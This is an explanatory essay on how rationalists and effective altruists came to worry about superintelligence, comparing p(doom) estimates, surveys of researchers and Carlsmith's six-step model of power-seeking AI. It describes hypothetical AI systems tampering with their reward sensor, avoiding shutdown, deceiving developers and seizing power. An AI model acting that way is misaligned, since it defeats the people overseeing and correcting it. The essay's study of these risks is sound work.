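# Why rationalists and effective altruists disagree about the risk from superintelligence and how much priority it deserves

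## Who the rationalists and effective altruists are, and how both came to worry about AI

The rationalists and the effective altruists are two overlapping movements, each roughly twenty years old, whose members did much to make the danger of advanced AI a public question. Rationalists study how people reason and how they could reason better. EA Forum's wiki entry *Rationality community* describes a community centred on the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, whose interests range from cognitive bias to threats to human survival. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time, and then do it. People in these movements put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from under 1% to above 95%.

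They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would go well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and a simple example shows why that might be hard. Some game-playing programs learn by trying actions and repeating whatever raises their score. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), points out that a more capable learner, no longer confined to a game, could alter the sensor that reports its reward to always show the maximum, and then avoid shutdown for as long as possible. This would correctly solve the problem as the programmers wrote it, but it is almost certainly not what they wanted.

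An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including futures in which people survive but have lost control for good.

### The rationalist route

Rationalism has its roots in the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded in 2000 to build superintelligence as fast as possible. They assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption within a few years. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, dates his change of mind to 2000–2003. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic survey by Campos and Schiff, dates the change in the institute's work to 2005.

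For Yudkowsky, the founder, at least, the worry about AI came first and led to his interest in rationality. He spent the early 2000s arguing on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and using technology to carry humans past their biological limits. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he grew frustrated with how the other members reasoned, tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), and went off to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required, hoping some of his students would join the research.

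The teaching happened on blogs, first on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson launched in November 2006 with Yudkowsky as the other main writer. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom among the blog's earliest contributors, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored it. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong with his Overcoming Bias posts, now known as the Sequences. The Sequences and his long Harry Potter fan fiction attracted many people who were interested in the psychology or the jokes.

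Yudkowsky accepted that many of these readers would never share his main concern. In a March 2009 essay in *Rationality*, on the site Read the Sequences, he advised supporters of different causes to present each one as a cool thing to do and to stop fighting over which was best, since the fight might reduce the total amount people gave. He said anyone who insisted on ranking causes by return per dollar could do so in a specialised subforum. Effective altruists built a movement around comparing causes in this way.

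### The effective altruist route

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell, which looked for charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and ready to expand. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in its first year. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) treats the group's founding as the start of the movement. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours followed in 2011, and the two Oxford groups then needed an umbrella legal entity to pay staff. On 3 December 2011, seventeen people helped choose its name, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The wider movement's name came from that decision,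 as MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* notes.

The phrase "effective altruism" had appeared earlier on the rationalist side. In January 2003 a contributor to the SL4 wiki wrote a page called "EffectiveAltruism", which argued that giving a thousand dollars to an AIDS charity was commendable, but that work towards the singularity (the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) did more lasting good.

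If it makes sense to ask which malaria charity saves more lives per dollar, it also makes sense to ask whether the next dollar should go to malaria, farm animals or pandemic prevention. Effective altruists call comparing problems in this way cause prioritisation. Karnofsky's version uses three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing) and tractability (how much further work would help). Effective altruists assessed AI in the same way, and for years GiveWell gave other causes priority over it.

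### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky heard about the risk in 2007 from people around Overcoming Bias, such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. They pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, an essay of about five pages which concludes that utilitarians should minimise existential risk above all else. He enjoyed their company but distrusted arguments that drew such sweeping conclusions from so little investigation. By June 2010 he was telling readers of GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Singularity Institute was still not a strong opportunity for donors.

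In May 2012 Karnofsky gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. He summarised their case roughly as follows. Within 20 to 100 years somebody may build an AI vastly more intelligent than humans. It will probably act to maximise some measure of value, its utility function, and nobody will be able to stop it from reshaping the world to that end. Humans care about only a tiny subset of the things a machine could maximise, so a utility function designed without great care will be fatal. Researchers therefore need a theory of "Friendly" utility functions before the machine exists.

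He thought that if this plan had any effect, it would increase the danger. Even if a hundred brilliant people checked the safety proof before anyone switched on the institute's Friendly AI, the proof could contain a mistake. It could also be valid but rest on a bad definition of safety, which is a familiar way for cryptographic systems to fail. Or the AI's model of the world could have a flaw that appeared only once the AI had started changing things. By the institute's own reasoning, even a small error of any of these kinds could be catastrophic, and the plan allowed no experiments along the way.

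Karnofsky proposed an alternative he called tool AI, and gave Google Maps as an example. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then shows its answer to a person, who can ignore it, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate those steps in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to arrive as a tool, and he complained that the institute had barely discussed the possibility. Yudkowsky had discussed a related idea in an earlier essay, where he argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague. Other people told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He answered that this might be true, but that such reckless developers would be unlikely to slow down to apply a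 theory of Friendliness, and that the sensible response would be security measures to stop the launch.

He also thought the scenario depended on too many specific events, above all a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised systems improved gradually, he thought, they would transform the world before AGI arrived, and a theory from 2012 would be about as useful as a plan for Facebook drawn up before the internet.

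Much of the rest was about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, it set itself no clear tests, and it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Supporters often told Karnofsky that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but still without a clear published answer. Karnofsky still called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and said that he planned to investigate it.

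### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's argument about tools rested on an assumption about experts, which he described in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016. He had supposed that any sufficiently important subject has a community of qualified people. If those people ignored the Singularity Institute, they presumably had strong counterarguments that they had never bothered to write down. The difference between tools and agents was his best guess at what they would say.

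Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, met more people who worked in machine learning, and began to suspect that there was no hidden rebuttal to the worries about AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject, or feared looking unserious if they discussed it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines might come to surpass humans and why people might fail to control them. Karnofsky, who had skimmed it before publication, thought its message was very close to MIRI's but clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

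Bostrom's book instead won a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". The critics Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher among them make the point about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from a safety conference that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 completed his change of mind. He thought the open letter that followed the conference was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.

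Karnofsky's change of mind was slightly odd, because he already knew Bostrom's argument and was moved by how other people received it. He had assumed that someone had a decisive reply, and he learned that nobody did. This removed a reason for dismissing the risk but did little to show that the risk is large. Some of his other reasons were technical. He had been counting on being able to interpret the inner workings of AI systems, but deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on data, produces systems that are hard to interpret. With reinforcement learning, the reward-driven method behind the game-playing programs, it seemed that a good agent might be easier to build than a good tool. He had considered both possibilities in 2012 and thought them unlikely.

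Karnofsky came to believe that no academic field could claim expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that hardly anyone had thought about them longer than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. In May 2016 he said the cause was still neglected, even though Bostrom's readers now included people like Elon Musk, who had given money for safety research. Karnofsky was by then running the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had grown up inside GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, and he announced that AI risk would be one of its major priorities.

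The case followed his three criteria. On importance, he saw a real chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines this as AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Malicious people could misuse it, or a system could cause a disaster while pursuing a badly specified goal. On neglectedness, very few researchers were working on these dangers, while a great many were making AI more capable. Tractability had long been his biggest doubt, because early safety work might not apply to the systems people eventually built. He came to worry less about this because transformative AI might be only 20 years away, and because conversations had turned up concrete technical problems that researchers could start on at once.

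Karnofsky still expected AI to do mostly good, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall. He made AI a priority because the stakes were so large. Yudkowsky had reached the subject by thinking about what a superintelligent machine would do, and he expected disaster unless somebody solved alignment first. The two men could now agree that AI belonged near the top of the list of priorities, though they disagreed about the probable outcome.

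In September 2016 Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from being a sceptic to an advocate of both work on AI risk and effective altruist organisations. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind. He acknowledged that his social circle had played a part, though he thought it was a minor one. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had come from Bostrom's institute.

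Other effective altruist organisations went further over the following decade. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI within ten years.

### Shared people, shared money and the groups of today

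The movements have long drawn on the same people. *Read The Sequences*, a post on the effective altruists' main forum, reminds readers who find the rationalists weird that many of their most valuable colleagues came to effective altruism through Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter story. The movements have also shared funding and buildings. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, although Open Philanthropy's co-founder had advised donors ten years earlier not to give to MIRI. The encyclopedia entry *Centre for Effective Altruism* places the centre in Trajan House in Oxford, alongside research groups on AI governance and global priorities.

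"Rationalist" and "effective altruist" are loose labels. Neither movement has formal membership, and many people would answer to both names. In *EA Safety* (2026), the writer Venkatesh Rao, an outside critic with friends among them, lumps rationalism, effective altruism and much of AI safety together as one loosely bounded "EA formation". Some people whom outsiders count as members decline the label. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism". By September 2026, officials in the Trump administration were using the name as an insult for anyone who wanted AI regulation, which gave people political reasons to be cautious about it too.

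Within AI safety, the field that tries to prevent disasters from advanced AI, a person's immediate circle often predicts their views better than the label "rationalist" or "effective altruist". MIRI now regards extinction as the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment. Campaigners such as PauseAI also want a halt and seek support from the general public. The researchers and grantmakers around Trajan House in Oxford and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, are closest to organised effective altruism. Others work inside the AI companies, and those at Anthropic tend to be more comfortable than the Oxford and Berkeley circle with racing to build the most capable systems. Academic machine-learning researchers have brought their own habits to safety work. Another, looser group worries less about a single misaligned machine than about what happens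 when many AI systems and human institutions interact.

AI ethics is a separate community, with roots in philosophy, law and the social sciences. Its members focus on discrimination, accountability and the concentration of power. Campos and Schiff find that the two camps share several concerns, including privacy, misinformation and lost jobs, and they caution that any division between them misdescribes many people on both sides.

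## What the probability estimates are and what each one measures

People who worry about AI often state a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Tim Tyler, a commenter on LessWrong, was using the term by 2010. The term reached the general public in September 2026, during a panic that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces to a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

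People who use the term p(doom) disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They also have different periods in mind. King (2024) complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term could mean AI killing us within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200. King added that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for AI killing us at any point in the future.

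Few of the best-known probability estimates are careful forecasts. Yudkowsky gave his to a journalist the first time they met, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave his to The Times of London, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted his in a tweet quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, wrote his in a forum comment. William MacAskill gave his on a podcast, and Toby Ord's comes from his book *The Precipice*.

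Scott Alexander and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, went into more detail. Alexander listed his probabilities in *My AI Opinions* (2026), and Christiano listed his in a 2023 post, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns into diagrams.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky (older) | 99.5% | AI kills the journalist he was talking to | None stated | None stated | 2025 or earlier |
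| Eliezer Yudkowsky (current) | No number; "everyone will die" in substance | Human extinction | None stated | Somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques | 2025 |
| Nate Soares | At least 95% | Human extinction | None stated | Current trends continue | August 2025 |
| Buck Shlegeris | About 35% | AI takeover | Next ten years | None | 2026 |
| Paul Christiano (older) | 22% | AI takeover | No deadline | None | April 2023 |
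| Scott Alexander | 20% | The first AIs that people could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | No deadline | Companies keep up their current safety effort | 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | None | September 2026 |
| Toby Ord (older) | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next hundred years | None | 2020 |
| William MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential catastrophe from AI, though he says it depends what one means | None stated | None stated | 2025 |

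Shlegeris and Hubinger are estimating different events, AI takeover and human extinction, so Shlegeris's much higher number doesn't show that he is more pessimistic. Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt expects that about half of the people then alive would die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives about a 9% chance of extinction, slightly below Hubinger's estimate. This comparison understates how much more pessimistic Hubinger is about extinction, because Greenblatt's estimate covers 300 years and Hubinger's covers only ten.

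### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Christiano's post gives three headline estimates because it separates AI takeover from the death of most people. An AI that took control of the world might leave some people alive, and a war with new weapons might kill most people without any AI taking control.

He put 22% on an AI takeover, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by smarter systems that those AIs build. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9. His estimates therefore imply that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing most people.

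His largest number was 46%, for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. He got there by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths, and a further 15% for things like a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. (The sum is a little loose. Some of the later takeovers would presumably happen after the ten years were up, unless he thought they would already be unavoidable by then.)

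Christiano has given a wide range of estimates, so a journalist who wants one number can choose among them. On a podcast, he put the chance of AI takeover at 10–20% and said the overall chance of doom soon after human-level AI might be more like 50/50. TechRadar used the 50% figure in the second half of its headline, which began *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*

Alexander's 20% has the same problem. If the first unstoppable AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned or faithfully serve a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war might come first. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, which brings his total to 44%, close to Christiano's 46%. People who quote Alexander usually quote the 20%.

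The gap can be much wider. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous computer science professor on the alignment team of a major AI lab estimated that AI had a 25% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

How bad disempowerment would be depends partly on one's values. Some people would not count it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to preferences that humans had reached after careful reflection. Others think losing control is most of the danger. So two people could expect the same future and still give different p(doom) estimates.

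### Conditions and deadlines

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding. This claim is conditional. A reader who thinks such a project would be fatal 95% of the time, but that governments have an even chance of preventing it, agrees with the book almost completely and has an overall p(doom) from this source of under 50%. A second reader might reach about the same figure by expecting nobody to stop the project and giving alignment a 50% chance of working. The two readers would disagree about nearly everything that matters for research and policy.

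Alexander's estimate depends on what companies and governments do. He puts the chance that the first unstoppable AIs will want to eliminate humanity at 20% given the effort companies are actually making on safety, and at 50% if they made only the effort that normal commercial incentives encouraged. He also thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If such a pause removed the danger altogether, the 40% chance of one would reduce his 20% to 12%.

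He leaves his estimate at 20%, for mostly sensible reasons. A pause is more likely in worlds that would have been safer anyway, and it would mainly postpone the danger. He suspects his estimate is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below if one is possible, and he rounds both to 20%. He also admits he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

The best evidence that deadlines and conditions affect these estimates comes from a 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, in which the same 75 researchers answered several versions of one question. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% at any time and 5% in the next 50 years. It was 25% when they imagined that nobody sympathetic to longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did or funded any further work on AI safety and governance. (Longtermism is the view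 that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.) These medians differ by up to a factor of five only because the questions were worded differently. For the same reason, it matters that Ord's estimate covers a hundred years and that Joseph Carlsmith's often-cited estimate stops at 2070.

### Yudkowsky's case against p(doom)

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), although his own estimate is the highest in the table. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025) reproduces in full, he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and just as they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom) to trade instead.

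He objects that a useful probability has to be conditional on what people do, and that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of how AI will go. He also thinks most people's numbers don't mean much because they haven't trained in calibration, which is learning to assign probabilities so that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Even for someone with that training, he says, forcing a rough intuition into a figure may distort their thinking. In practice, he thinks people treat the number like an astrological sign, and this puts pressure on them when they should be thinking about the underlying questions. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

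Commenters on the post found problems with his replacement. It does not specify who would carry out the policy, or how much risk could remain for the policy to still count as preventing extinction, and almost any policy leaves some risk. Several measures might also work together even if each is insufficient alone.

One commenter thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" was a perfectly reasonable question, because people who work on preventing a takeover need to know how likely it is under various assumptions, such as whether AI systems are scheming against their developers or whether the leading company has a few years' lead in which to be careful. The commenter accepts Yudkowsky's point about conditions but keeps the probabilities. This approach seems right to methodical forecasters because it is hard to say that a policy is sufficient without some estimate of how it changes the risk.

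Another defence is that numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Alexander, for example, noticed the tension between his 20% and his 40% chance of a pause only because he had written both down in his list. But the same passage supports Yudkowsky's astrology complaint, since Alexander then wondered whether he was keeping the number for social reasons.

The objection that the same estimate can reflect different pictures is harder to answer. A commenter compared p(doom) to an average. Two people who each report an average of seven will probably assume they agree, although their data may not overlap at all. Before they exchanged averages, they at least knew that they knew nothing about each other's data.

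The host of Doom Debates, an interview show that asks its guests for a p(doom), grants much of this. He says that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone were somewhere between 10% and 90%. More than a third of his guests fall outside that range. In one debate, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said over 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball said under 0.1%, and the host thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy. In his view, a p(doom) gives about one bit of information, but an important one. Most of the figures don't seem to support finer distinctions than that.

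Harford, who is outside both movements, doubts that exchanging p(doom)s is a good way to start a conversation about AI. His standard is the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's method, which is to define an objective outcome, set a deadline and wait. That method is unsatisfactory for scoring forecasts of human extinction. Tetlock is part of a newer project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people can observe these and perhaps learn something about the larger ones. The AI forecasters give less than a 5% chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050.

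Harford also tells of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even an exactly correct forecast might not have helped them, because they did not think seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

### Two surveys of people who work on AI risk

In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) reports a survey he ran while working at MIRI, which put the same two questions to every respondent. Both asked how likely it was that the future would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. One asked about this happening because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and the other about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

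For the research question, Bensinger asked people to compare our future with that of a similar world that made a huge effort on safety, for example by having ten thousand top researchers work on it for 200 subjective years before AGI arrived. Someone who thought alignment might fail even then could give a lower probability for this question than for the one about AI systems' behaviour.

He sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. About 117 people received it and 44 replied. The median answer was 20% to the question about too little research and 30% to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended. The means were roughly 30% and 40%. One person answered about 2% to both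 questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give a probability above 10% for something close to the research question. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did, and he publicly reported that his prediction was wrong.

The survey is too small to support a comparison between MIRI, the rationalists' oldest AI organisation, and Open Philanthropy, the effective altruists' largest funder. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI and four at Open Philanthropy, while 17 of the 44 gave no affiliation. On the question about AI systems' behaviour, the MIRI respondents' mean was 80%, and the Open Philanthropy respondents answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. These answers fit the two organisations' reputations, and they show that at least some Open Philanthropy staff were privately very worried.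 But the Open Philanthropy answers span 44 percentage points, which is more than the 30 points between the two highest of them and MIRI's mean.

Respondents also interpreted the same wording differently. One gave 50% for AI systems not doing what people intended, but said the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another was unsure whether "drastically less" included a future that was far better than the present but not as good as it could have been.

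Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey the same year got much lower answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though their question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which if anything should have raised the answers. Only one of their 43 respondents with a stated affiliation was from MIRI, compared with five of Bensinger's 27. Their survey also listed possible answers, fourteen below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger acknowledged that people who knew his views might have given him higher answers. Nobody has worked out how much each of these factors affected the results.

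A more recent survey went to attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

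The question did not mention AI, and it combined two outcomes that some respondents wanted to separate. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another expected most of the extinction risk to come from events such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

The organisers also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2033. People who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

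Respondents also rated whether each area should get more or fewer resources, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Work on people using AI to seize power, such as to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Work on making a surviving civilisation's future better averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, although concern about it had brought many people into the field. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards spending less. When respondents chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, they chose advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy most often. Technical safety research came tenth of fourteen, chosen by 15%.

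Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organisers had partly selected attendees for agreeing with the circle around Constellation and Trajan House, and had then given them a reading list that included memos by high-status people arguing for more work on AI-enabled human takeovers. He thought that presenting the poll as the views of AI safety leaders mostly amplified existing voices. He guessed that the circle accounts for about 30% of the thinking in the field. He also thought the −0.14 might be due to the poll's wording, because some respondents would vote for more of everything while others would assume a fixed budget.

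An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views but thought Kulveit overstated the effect of the reading, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered before they read any. This is a fair defence of the answers about resources, but it does not help much with the 25% estimate, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely become leaders in reducing it.

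Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, worried more about averaging all the attendees' answers than about who was invited. He considered only a few people in each camp real thought leaders, and a gathering this size includes many others. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI's camp or Dan Hendrycks from academic machine learning. Ngo listed five camps outside the Constellation and Trajan House circle, and one attendee thought about two and a half of them were decently represented.

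### The wider field of AI research

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

That is a fifth of the Summit median, but the Summit question included disempowerment and causes other than AI, so the two groups' views may be closer than their medians. They also answered more than two years apart, and AI systems improved a great deal in between. Still, it is remarkable that the typical researcher in a field would give a 5% chance that it leads to something as bad as extinction.

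Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. The difference may arise because the arguments for worry are good and become more persuasive on closer study, or because people who were already worried spend more time on the subject. Nearly all of Bensinger's and the Summit's respondents had thought about it a great deal, so either explanation could apply to their estimates too.

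## How multiplying steps produces low or high estimates

Most respondents to these surveys gave one figure for the whole catastrophe. Some forecasters instead split it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. They have to estimate each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. For example, to find the chance that a match is rained off tomorrow, they would multiply the chance of rain by the chance that the organisers cancel when it rains, rather than by how often they cancel in general. If the chance of rain is 50% and the chance of cancellation when it rains is 40%, there is a 20% chance that the match is rained off.

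The probability that three steps all happen is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). This is a theorem, so people argue instead about which numbers to put in and whether a catastrophe requires all the steps.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He considers one danger only: AI systems that seek power over people because power would help them achieve badly specified goals. His deadline is 2070, which many of his readers could expect to live to see. These are his steps, each with his probability that it happens if all the earlier ones do:

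1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as science, military strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans. 65%, from his own forecast of AI progress, which he invited readers to replace with theirs.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. 80%. His main doubt was that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work.
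3. It is much harder to build a system of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build one that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy. 40%. Deception could make a dangerous system look attractive, but he expected developers to be watching for it.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%. He expected smaller accidents to give some warning, but was pessimistic about countries coordinating.
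5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40%. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from losing the world.
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe. 95%, though he had not thought about this one very much.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that skip a step, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He therefore regards the 5% as a lower bound, even for this one kind of danger.

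It is also very unstable. His low-end figures for each step gave about 1%, and his high-end figures gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Suppose somebody answers 90%, 95%, 80%, 90%, 80% and 95%. Each answer is at most double Carlsmith's, and the last is the same, so the disagreement at any one step would seem fairly ordinary. But the product is about 47%, nine times his.

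### From 5% to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, and he explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Dividing his earlier 5% by the 65% chance that the systems get built gives about 8%, which implied that he would be 92% confident of avoiding this catastrophe once they existed. He tried to imagine facing a machine, or billions of them, that outstripped humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest.

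Carlsmith had noticed an implication of his own figures and did not believe it, though he had learned nothing new about any of the six steps. This is a sensible check, but it relies on an intuition about the whole danger, which splitting the danger into steps was supposed to improve on. Carlsmith knows that fear can mislead. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that they will feel more frightened on the plane, but this is no reason to think now that the plane will crash. He trusts his imagined future self on AI mainly because that self will have seen more evidence.

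### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review a draft and give their own probabilities. The probabilities in the twelve published reviews range from about one in five million to more than 77%. The table shows some of them, along with estimates from a later group of 21 superforecasters, who are generalists with proven records on short-range questions.

| Reviewer | Systems possible | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | Trillion-dollar damage | Humanity loses power | Counts as catastrophe | Overall |
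|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Superforecasters (2023) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
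| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for the steps about incentives, alignment and trillion-dollar damage, but his final estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's. One reason is that he thought AI systems that nobody managed to correct might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones.

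Wallace's 2% estimate is lower than Carlsmith's 5% only because Wallace doubted that anyone could build the systems by 2070. If someone can, Wallace's figures imply a 17% chance that humanity loses power, while Carlsmith's imply 8%.

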